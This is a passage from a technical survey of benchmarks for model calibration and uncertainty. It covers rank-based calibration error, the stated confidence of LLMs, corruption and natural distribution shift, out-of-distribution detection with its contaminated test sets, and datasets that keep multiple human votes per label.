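The Amazon and Yelp sets are large enough to test how well calibration measures work. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) ran four ready-made sentiment classifiers, two of them trained on SST-2, on 50,000 Amazon reviews. They used all 50,000 to estimate each model's calibration error, with a correction for chance. Then they repeatedly drew samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews and checked which measure came closest to that estimate. They calculated the error from squared gaps, using the predicted probability of "positive" rather than the confidence in the chosen answer.

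The binned estimates depended heavily on the number of bins. Ten bins worked well for a classifier trained on tweets and another trained to predict star ratings in several languages, but not for the two SST-2 models. One bin for every 20 reviews made the error look too large for all four models at every sample size, because each bin still held about 20 reviews and chance added as much to its gap in a sample of 10,000 as in a sample of 100.

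Their own measure, rankECE, needs no bins. It sorts the reviews by the model's probability $p_i$, takes the difference between the label $y_i$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and that probability, and multiplies the differences of neighbouring reviews:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i - p_i)(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1})$$

If the model is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel out, so the average is zero. If its probabilities in some range are all 0.1 too high, both differences average −0.1 and their product averages 0.01, which is the squared gap. RankECE was closer to the reference than the binned estimates were for all four models, and repeating the experiment on Yelp gave similar results. The reference is itself a binned estimate, so this comparison is less certain than the paper's simulations, where the true error was known.

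### Topics, requests and toxic comments

20 Newsgroups contains about 20,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups, and the model predicts which group each post came from. Researchers can also train a model on some groups and test it on unfamiliar text from the others, as Ovadia and colleagues did.

CLINC tests whether a digital assistant can detect requests outside its scope. It has 22,500 requests that fit one of 150 intents, such as checking a bank balance or booking a flight, and 1,200 that fit none. The out-of-scope requests are also short, ordinary things a user might ask an assistant, so a model can't detect them by their style, as it might detect a news article among film reviews. CLINC also avoids the difficulty with restaurant reviews, because a confident prediction isn't justified when no intent is correct.

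The Wikipedia toxicity data consist of comments from the pages where editors discuss articles. People labelled about 10% of the comments toxic, so a model that gives every comment a 90% probability of being harmless would do well on accuracy and calibration. Benchmarks on these data therefore also need to score how well a model ranks comments or chooses when to decline to answer. Such a score shows whether sending the least certain comments to a human moderator would catch the model's mistakes. These benchmarks often add comments from news websites as a second domain.

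### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a review without training on any labelled reviews if the user describes the labels and asks it to choose one. Its confidence can be measured as the probability it gave to the words of its answer, or as a number it gives when asked how confident it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that either measure can be well calibrated when the other is not.

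Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, tested eight models on a task close to sentiment analysis. The models rated how positive or negative the emotion in a text was on a scale from 0 to 100. They also stated the probability that their rating was within a set distance of the human rating, such as 10 points. Some of the results:

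| Model | Source of confidence | Rank correlation with human ratings | ECE | Brier score on correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | stated | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5-nano | stated | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | stated | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | stated | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | stated | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | token probabilities | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

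GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-Flash ranked the texts much as people did, but their stated confidence was far off. A model that reported 50% for every rating would get a Brier score of 0.25, better than any score in the table, including that of Qwen2.5-7B's token probabilities, which look good on ECE alone. The task is harder than choosing between "positive" and "negative" because a rating can be on the right side of the scale and still count as wrong. These errors therefore probably overstate how badly the models would do on ordinary sentiment labels.

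Wang and colleagues also used labelled examples to try to correct the models' confidences. They favour temperature scaling because other methods, such as Platt scaling, squeezed most confidences into a narrow range. But Platt scaling improved the Brier score more when GPT-5-mini rated how calm or excited the emotion in a text was, lowering it from 0.58 to 0.11, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.25. The likely reason is that few of these ratings, perhaps one in eight, were close enough to count as right, so accurate confidences would have been well below 50%. Temperature scaling cannot lower a confidence of 80% past 50%, whereas Platt scaling can.

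Miscalibrated confidence can also distort an analysis that relies on it. In another of their experiments, GPT-5-nano rated whether sentences from US Federal Reserve meetings favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. The researchers then estimated how strongly this stance was related to inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's ratings. Keeping only the ratings with a stated confidence above 90 lowered it to 0.026, when it should have moved closer to the human estimate. The data came from only 37 sets of minutes, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

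*Op-Fed* (2025) used ordinary class labels on transcripts of Federal Reserve meetings. The ECE of the stated confidence for recognizing opinions was 0.20 for GPT-5, 0.13 for GPT-5 nano and 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.1. For recognizing monetary policy, it was 0.14 for GPT-5 and 0.06 for GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 nano was better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 on both tasks, as it was in Wang and colleagues' study. Neither study used SST-2, IMDb, Yelp or Amazon reviews, and all of these models have newer successors, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well calibrated current models are when classifying reviews.

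### Has high accuracy made these datasets less useful?

SST-2 gives only a rough measure of how well accurate models estimate uncertainty, because they make so few mistakes on it. A model with 97% accuracy gets about 26 wrong of the 872 sentences that most researchers use. If its average confidence is 98%, it should get only about 17 wrong. That difference of 9 is about twice the typical variation from chance, so the test can barely detect the overconfidence. Scores for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones are also less reliable, because they depend on the model's confidence in those 26 wrong answers.

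Larger collections make up for this with their size. At the same accuracy, a model makes about 12,000 mistakes on the Amazon test set, enough to measure small calibration errors. But some of these mistakes may come from ratings that don't match the text. If a customer writes a friendly review but gives two stars because the parcel came late, a model that confidently calls the text positive is counted as overconfident. As models become more accurate, such cases may make up a larger share of their remaining mistakes.

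Models make more errors on SST-5 and DynaSent than on the two-class sets, and both keep the neutral texts that the two-class sets remove. Moving from film to restaurant reviews was already too easy a test of a new domain for Desai and Durrett's purposes in 2020. A harder test would train a model on ordinary reviews and evaluate it on DynaSent's sentences, where it makes many mistakes and its confidence should fall accordingly.

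## What happens when the test data differ from the training data?

A model's inputs change after training, for example when people replace cameras, seasons change or online shops add new products. The model's confidence may then no longer match its accuracy, even if it did on the original test set. Benchmarks simulate these changes with altered inputs that keep their labels, such as blurred photographs, or with inputs that belong to none of the classes in the training data.

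### Altered versions of ImageNet

Four test sets are in common use for networks trained on ImageNet:

| Test set | What changes | Images | Classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C | blur, noise and other corruptions | 50,000, each in many corrupted copies | 1,000 |
| ImageNetV2 | newly collected photographs | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions | 30,000 | 200 |
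| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 7,500 | 200 |

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made ImageNet-C in 2019 by running ImageNet's validation images through software filters. Its 15 main types of corruption cover noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital faults (such as heavy JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted copies. A photograph's copies all show the same object, so any drop in accuracy from one level to the next must come from the corruption.

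ImageNetV2 is a test set of new, unaltered photographs. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected them by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, but networks were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on them than on the original test images.

By design, ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a ResNet-50's accuracy on it is close to zero and its ECE is roughly its average confidence. When researchers test a network on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A, they usually ignore its 800 outputs for classes that aren't in the dataset, which changes both its accuracy and its confidence.

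### Which methods stay calibrated under shift?

Ovadia and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on images, text and advertising data:

| Training data | Network | Shifted data | Data from no known class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | LeNet | rotated or displaced digits | letters (Not-MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 20 layers | 16 corruptions at five severities | house numbers (SVHN) |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 50 layers | the same 16 corruptions | none |
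| 20 Newsgroups, 10 of the groups | LSTM, an older text network | posts from the other 10 groups | sentences from a general text collection |
| Criteo advertising data | small network, 3 hidden layers | randomly replaced categories | none |

They tested the unchanged softmax probability, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and variational Bayesian networks. They also tried cheaper versions of dropout and the variational method that affect only the network's last layer. For ImageNet, the quartiles and medians below are taken over all the corrupted versions of the test set:

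| Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax unchanged | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Variational, last layer only | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
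| Ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption increased, but the ensemble held up best. Its median ECE was less than a third of the unchanged network's, and its lead over temperature scaling was larger on the harder corruptions.

Temperature scaling corrects confidence poorly on corrupted images because it uses a temperature fitted to clean ones. Suppose a two-class network's confidence is always 95% on clean images, but it is right 90% of the time. A temperature of 1.34 lowers its confidence to 90%. On blurred images, its confidence is 80%, but it is right only 60% of the time. The same temperature lowers the 80% to 74%, which is still 14 points too high. An ensemble's correction varies with the input, because averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence most where they disagree, and they tend to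 disagree more on corrupted images.

On CIFAR-10, single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption than ordinary ones, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more parameters. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit, although larger ensembles of up to 50 were slightly better.

How well dropout performs depends on the metric. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling. On corrupted ImageNet images, it did have a lower ECE, but its median Brier score was worse than both temperature scaling's and the unchanged network's, probably because its classifications were less accurate.

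Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. The Criteo data record whether people clicked on an online advertisement, with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features for each of 37 million cases. The researchers replaced categories at random to imitate how they appear and disappear over time. On the shifted data, temperature scaling had a median ECE of 0.113, compared with 0.097 for the unmodified network. This is probably because the network was slightly underconfident on the original data, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence, and the shift then made it overconfident. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, but its median ECE of 0.100 was also no better than the unmodified network's.

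On MNIST, the variational network was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had by far the best Brier score on strongly shifted ones. This ranking did not carry over to the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the variational network's median ECE was 0.064, worse than the ensemble's 0.037. The researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet, and on Criteo its ECE was 0.254, the worst of any method.

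For inputs from no known class, Ovadia and colleagues looked at entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the $K$ classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets the same share, so it should be high for unfamiliar inputs. Most of the MNIST networks had very low entropy on letters. Only the ensemble's entropy was consistently higher on posts from the ten unfamiliar newsgroups than on familiar posts. The ensemble was also best at recognizing unfamiliar bacteria from their DNA, but it still did not do well. In a test that mixed 10 known types with 60 unknown ones, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

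### Shifts that occur naturally

Software can blur a photograph, but it can't easily imitate a new camera location or a new group of customers. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, therefore assembled ten datasets in which the shift comes from a real application. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared Bayesian methods on six of them:

| Dataset | Task | Shifted test data |
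| --- | --- | --- |
| iWildCam | identify the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera | cameras in new locations |
| FMoW | identify the type of building or land use in a satellite image | other years |
| RxRx1 | identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received | new experimental batches |
| PovertyMap | estimate an area's wealth from a satellite image | countries not used in training |
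| CivilComments | decide whether a comment is toxic | comments that mention particular social groups |
| Amazon | predict a review's star rating | new reviewers |

Many of the scores are based on the cases where a model does worst. The FMoW score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model is least accurate, and the Amazon score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Poor performance on a small group can therefore lower these scores even when the average accuracy is high.

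Seligmann and colleagues also wanted to know whether models were overconfident or underconfident, so they removed the absolute value from ECE:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right)$$

The bins cancel out of this sum, so signed ECE is the model's accuracy minus its average confidence. It is negative for an overconfident model. Overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others, but this rarely happened. Most models were overconfident on nearly all their predictions, or underconfident on nearly all of them, so the size of signed ECE was usually close to ordinary ECE.

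On the three image classification tasks, ensembles were generally more accurate and less overconfident than single networks, though some became underconfident. Ensembles of Bayesian neural networks, such as ones using Monte Carlo dropout, were only slightly more accurate and slightly better calibrated than ordinary deep ensembles.

Ensembles did not help on the two text tasks, which used DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members were too alike because they started from the same pretrained model. Xiao and colleagues explained their weak text ensembles the same way. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the image ensembles also started from a shared pretrained network, with only their last layers initialized differently, yet they did help. DistilBERT itself may be part of the reason, since the study tested no other text model.

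A variational method applied to the last layer gave the highest accuracy on both text tasks. It was no better calibrated than ordinary training, and on the Amazon dataset it was significantly more overconfident.

In PovertyMap, models predict an area's wealth as a number rather than a class, so the researchers checked the ranges that the models predicted. If a model assigns each range an 80% chance of containing the true wealth, about 80% of the ranges should contain it. Methods that combined several solutions were consistently better calibrated than those based on a single one, though all had similar accuracy.

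Seligmann and colleagues also measured how closely each method approximated the ideal Bayesian calculation on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using an extremely compute-intensive simulation as the reference. Single networks with Monte Carlo dropout were closer to the reference than ordinary deep ensembles were. This casts doubt on the explanation that deep ensembles do well under shift because they approximate the Bayesian ideal, although other researchers have questioned the reference's accuracy.

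### Testing on classes the model has never seen

An OOD detector assigns each input a score and flags the input as unfamiliar if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The simplest score is the model's confidence. Other detectors use the features, which are the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer from which it computes its logits. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. For an input with features $h(x)$, it finds the nearest of the class averages $\mu_c$:

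$$d(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary, so a given distance counts more in directions where familiar images hardly differ.

AUROC here measures how well the score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones across all thresholds. A working detector needs a single threshold, so benchmarks also report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR@95). Researchers define FPR@95 in two ways. Some set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and report the fraction of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. Others set it so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, and report the fraction of familiar inputs it also flags.

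The two definitions of FPR@95 can give very different numbers. Suppose a detector easily recognizes 80% of unfamiliar images as unfamiliar, but gives the other 20%, the lookalikes, the same distribution of scores as familiar images. Its AUROC is 0.90. If it accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepts 95% of the lookalikes, which make up 19% of all unfamiliar images, so FPR@95 is 19% by one definition. To flag 95% of unfamiliar images, it has to flag three quarters of the lookalikes and therefore three quarters of the familiar images, so FPR@95 is 75% by the other definition.

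Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, use the definition that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. OpenOOD is a shared benchmark that tests detectors on fixed collections of images. "Near" collections resemble the training data, and "far" ones differ more obviously:

| Training data | Near | Far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
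| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet, or 200 of its classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For CIFAR, the near images show single objects, while the far ones show digits, patterns or scenery. ImageNet's classes are too varied to divide images by content in this way, so the researchers called a collection near if existing detectors performed poorly on it. The finding that detectors do better on far images is therefore true by definition for ImageNet.

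OpenOOD also provides unfamiliar images for tuning detectors, from classes that don't appear in the test. Several earlier studies had tuned their detectors on the test images. The first version of OpenOOD had a similar flaw, because some of the unfamiliar classes available for training also appeared in its test.

### How many unfamiliar images do detectors catch?

Most early studies drew their unfamiliar images from a different dataset. A network could then recognize them by superficial differences, such as image quality. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, avoided this in their benchmark UIMNET by taking both groups from ImageNet. They grouped ImageNet's classes by visual similarity, trained networks on 266 classes from one side of the main division, and used 266 classes from the other side as unfamiliar ones. They set the threshold so that each detector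 would accept about 95% of familiar images. These results are for ResNet-50 networks, with entropy as the score:

| Method | Accuracy, known classes | ECE, known classes | AUROC, known against unseen classes | Unseen-class images caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ordinary network | 76.2% | 0.050 | 0.869 | 38.2% |
| Ensemble of five | 78.2% | 0.030 | 0.874 | 37.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.4% | 0.054 | 0.859 | 35.7% |
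| MIMO | 76.8% | 0.050 | 0.871 | 40.3% |
| Softened labels | 76.3% | 0.035 | 0.843 | 31.8% |

The ordinary network had a respectable AUROC of 0.87 but missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images, even though they came from visually dissimilar classes. Better calibration on known classes did not improve detection. The ensemble had a much lower ECE than the single network but detected no more of the unfamiliar images, and training on softened labels lowered ECE but made detection worse.

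MIMO is a single network that learns to classify several images at once. At test time, it receives the same image in every input and averages its predictions, which gives it some of the variety of an ensemble with much less computation. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz recommend either MIMO or an ensemble of ordinary networks. The evidence for either is modest because the differences in detection were small and each result averages only three random splits of the training data.

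Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, made the difficulty of the test adjustable. They took unfamiliar classes from ImageNet-21K and tested 525 classifiers trained on ordinary ImageNet. The procedure for each classifier was as follows:

1. Run 150 images of every unfamiliar class through the classifier and record its average confidence for each class.
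2. Sort the classes from lowest to highest average confidence.
3. Form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes and select eleven of them, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10).
4. Measure AUROC on 50 other images of each class in the selected groups.

All the classifiers did worse as the level rose, and at level 10 they were close to guessing. This is partly by design, because each classifier's level 10 contains the classes about which it was most confident. The viceroy butterfly is an extreme case. It looks so much like the monarch, an ImageNet class, that every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

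Each classifier has its own test images, so two classifiers' AUROC values at the same level may come from different images. A fixed set of hard images would avoid this, but it can favour some networks over others. ImageNet-O, an earlier collection, consists of images that fooled a ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 did worse on it than any of the other 524 classifiers. Most unfamiliar classes were easy for some classifiers and hard for others.

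More accurate classifiers were usually better detectors, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, so accuracy is a poor guide for choosing among them.

The best choice of score varied between networks. Replacing softmax confidence with the highest logit made detection worse for most classifiers, but improved it by 10.6% for ViT-L/32-384, which was already the best of them. Monte Carlo dropout improved detection, although in the researchers' other study of ImageNet classifiers it had made confidence worse at separating right from wrong answers. Much of the improvement in detection came from using entropy as the score, since dropout added only a little compared with entropy alone.

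Zhang and colleagues likewise found that no detector was best on every dataset. In their tests of nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, training on artificially altered images also helped detection. OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), ranks methods separately on six benchmarks and has no overall winner.

### "Unfamiliar" images that contain familiar objects

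Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that many of the unfamiliar images in these tests are not unfamiliar at all. They looked through 400 random images from each of twelve collections used with ImageNet and counted those that showed an object from one of its 1,000 classes. Some of the results:

| Collection | Images showing a known class |
| --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
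| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' test images | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole class overlaps, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases an object from a training class appears by chance, such as a plate beside a table knife. Such images lower the scores of good networks. A vision transformer confidently recognized the oranges behind a flying fox, which the test counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 wrongly called the animal a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted this as a success.

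Images of known classes in an out-of-distribution test set greatly distort scores. In SSB-hard, 41.6% of the images show known ImageNet classes. Suppose a perfect detector scores these images just as it scores ordinary ImageNet images. If it accepts 95% of the ordinary images, it also accepts 95% of these. Its false positive rate is then about 40% instead of zero, and its AUROC is 0.79 instead of 1. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the known-class images from several collections, false positive rates fell sharply, in some cases by more than half. They fell further for the Mahalanobis distance than for softmax confidence, so the contaminated tests had understated the advantage of the Mahalanobis distance.

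Their replacement, NINCO, contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. The researchers inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed or might show a known object. OpenOOD v1.5 adopted NINCO but also kept SSB-hard, which is more than eight times as large. Galil and colleagues had tried to prevent overlap by removing classes that contain or belong to an ImageNet class, and pairs that usually appear together, such as pool tables and pool balls. But filtering by class can't detect a known object in the background, and it also missed some overlapping classes, such as "orange tree" and "orange".

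Detectors still did badly on some classes of clean images. Bitterwolf and colleagues' best detector, which applied the Mahalanobis distance to a vision transformer, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, often as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, often as bagels. The images contained enough information to recognize the seals, since a transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, identified 92% of them.

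The researchers also tried 17 kinds of simple artificial image, such as all-black or all-white ones, which a faulty camera might produce. The same detector rejected the plain black, white and grey images. But the Mahalanobis distance accepted all of them when applied to a ConvNeXt network, even though that network's softmax confidence rejected them all.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

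In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a problem that cleaner test sets would not solve. They argue that a classifier's confidence shows how clearly one known class beats the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A network that learns to tell cars from trucks has no reason to learn what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may confidently call a dog a truck. Conversely, a photograph that shows two known objects can get low confidence even though it is entirely familiar. When Li and colleagues compared such ImageNet photographs with images from unseen classes, confidence and similar scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

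Feature-based detectors have a related problem. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, the researchers trained an additional classifier on the features of both known and unseen classes, which a real detector could not do. Even with one of the largest networks available, this classifier's AUROC for detecting ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from unseen classes, fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse, largely because the features that matter can't be identified in advance. Choosing the best features for each unfamiliar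 dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the choice that worked for one dataset made detection worse on others.

Two pieces of their evidence are weaker than they appear. On the "striped" images from Textures, every confidence-based score did about as well as guessing, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had noticed that many of those images show zebras, an ImageNet class. In an experiment with text, a model trained on MNLI accepted more than 95% of SNLI examples as familiar. SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, so high confidence may have been justified.

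Li and colleagues also consider the usual proposals for fixing detectors:

- A "none of the above" class helps only if its training examples resemble the inputs that appear later. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "none of the above". It recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters.
- Training a network to be uncertain about a large set of unfamiliar images improved detection on most test sets. But it lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%.
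- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the model sees more data from the known classes. With unlimited data it would disappear, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In an experiment with three classes, a Bayesian network became worse at detection as its training set grew.

Another proposal is to model the familiar data directly and flag inputs that are improbable under the model. Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example why even a perfect model may not be the best detector. Suppose familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The evidence that a value $x$ is unfamiliar is the ratio of the two densities:

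$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})} = \frac{e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{2x-2}$$

The ratio grows with $x$, so the best detector flags high values, and its AUROC is 0.92. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, so it scores them as equally suspicious, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model centred far to the left of 0 would describe the familiar data badly but detect unfamiliar values better, because its density falls steadily as $x$ rises. But nobody would have a reason to choose that model without knowing where the unfamiliar values lie.

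Li and colleagues conclude that using classifiers in this way is fundamentally flawed. That is a strong conclusion, given that the largest network's features contained most of the information needed to detect even a difficult set, and the researchers themselves recommend pretraining on many classes. The argument about ensembles also concerns unlimited data, but real training sets are limited. In practice, ensembles did best in Ovadia and colleagues' tests on newsgroups and bacteria but brought no clear gain over an ordinary network in UIMNET.

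The criticism is hardest to answer when a detector is given both altered images of known classes and images of unseen classes. A well-calibrated network should be less confident about a blurred dog than a sharp one, but a detector that relies on confidence may then flag the blurred dog as unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues test for this in what they call full-spectrum detection. The detector must accept altered images of known classes, like those in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, while still rejecting images of unseen classes. All the approaches they tested did significantly worse on this than on the standard test.

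## What should a model say when the correct label is itself in doubt?

Most of the benchmarks described so far store one correct label per item, but some items have no clear correct label, such as a mixed film review or a photograph too blurred to tell a cat from a dog. A model that splits its probability 60/40 on such an item may be as accurate as anyone could be, yet the benchmark compares its prediction with a single label.

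### Scoring a forecast against ten votes

Suppose ten people read a review, and six call it positive and four call it negative. One model gives "positive" a probability of 60% and another gives it 99%. A benchmark can score these forecasts against the majority label, or against each of the ten votes in turn and average the results. Lower scores are better:

| Score | 60% forecast | 99% forecast |
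| --- | --- | --- |
| NLL, majority label | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Brier score, majority label | 0.32 | 0.0002 |
| NLL, all ten votes | 0.67 | 1.85 |
| Brier score, all ten votes | 0.48 | 0.78 |

Scoring against the majority label also reverses the result for calibration. On 100 reviews whose labels all split this way, the majority label is always "positive", so the 60% model has an ECE of 0.40 and the 99% model has an ECE of 0.01.

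NLL and the Brier score are still proper with majority labels, but the model has to forecast the majority vote instead of a single reader's vote. If the label were the vote of one randomly chosen reader, it would be "positive" 60% of the time, and the 60% forecast would score better over many reviews. The majority of five readers would be "positive" 68% of the time, and the majority of 100 readers 97%. So if a benchmark collects more votes but keeps only the majority, a model needs more confidence about the same review to look calibrated.

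Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025) point out in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* that real datasets contain no ground truth for uncertainty, since they show whether an answer was wrong but not how likely it was to be wrong. For two classes, Pignet and colleagues prove that AUROC for separating right from wrong answers is still highest when the score ranks cases by their true probability of error. When the labels come from a majority vote, though, "error" means disagreeing with the majority.

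### Datasets that keep the votes

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built the CIFAR-10H dataset by asking people to sort the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into the ten classes. Each person sorted 200 images, giving 511,400 votes in total, or about 51 per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are small. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs, so a study of those would need many more votes.

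Networks trained on ordinary labels often chose the same class as most people but spread the rest of their probability differently. The researchers trained eight kinds of network on 9,000 of the images at a time, once with ordinary labels and once with the vote shares. On other CIFAR-10 images, training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered NLL from 0.7 to 0.5, even though the test used ordinary labels. Confidence fell a lot on wrong answers but only slightly on right ones. Some of the improvement in NLL may come from reduced overconfidence, which temperature scaling might also have achieved.

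*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a text benchmark. It draws mainly on SNLI and MNLI, where the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. The official label is the majority of five votes. Nie and colleagues took about 3,100 items on which only three of the five annotators had chosen that label, and collected 100 new votes for each.

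The majority label from the 100 new annotators differed from the official label for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. One text described a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the new ones thought the text neither implied nor contradicted this. Other items were ambiguous. One described a person gliding under a huge parachute, and the new annotators split 50 to 50 over the statement that the person was "falling to safety".

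Nie and colleagues also measured how far the models' probabilities were from the vote shares, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

| Forecast | Distance, SNLI items | Distance, MNLI items | Agreement with new majority, MNLI items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal probability for all three labels | 0.38 | 0.30 | n/a |
| BERT-base | 0.23 | 0.31 | 56% |
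| RoBERTa-large | 0.22 | 0.31 | 64% |
| Votes of 100 other people | 0.06 | 0.07 | 86% |

On the MNLI items, none of the nine models came closer to the annotators' votes than a forecast of one third for each label. The models would do better on typical items, because the researchers had selected these because annotators disagreed on them. The researchers also used the softmax probabilities unchanged, so part of the gap between the models and the votes is probably ordinary overconfidence.

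Accuracy fell from about 90% on the items people agreed on most to about 50% on those they agreed on least. Most of the models' shared mistakes were therefore on items where people disagree, and a single label is least informative for those items.

The sentiment dataset DynaSent keeps five readers' votes for each sentence. If 60% of all readers would call a sentence positive, the share among five readers is typically off by about 22 percentage points, compared with 7 points for 50 readers and 5 points for 100. Five votes are too few to determine the right forecast for one sentence, but they are enough to compare two models' average NLL over thousands of sentences, because the errors largely cancel out.

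### Relabelling ImageNet

Many ImageNet photographs have several correct labels. The dataset's makers searched the web for a class name and asked people whether each photograph showed that class. A photograph of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard therefore got whichever label the search had used.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, reassessed the labels of the 50,000 validation images. They used six networks to propose labels and kept the original label wherever all the networks agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged whether each proposed label was correct. An image can have several of the new labels, called ReaL, and an answer counts as right if it matches any of them. About 29% of the re-examined images showed several objects or fitted class names with the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

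ReaL also showed that networks had learned the biases of the original labelling procedure. On images labelled "desktop computer", choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original label 30% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time. Their confidence therefore probably reflects which object the procedure tended to label, as well as what the photograph shows.

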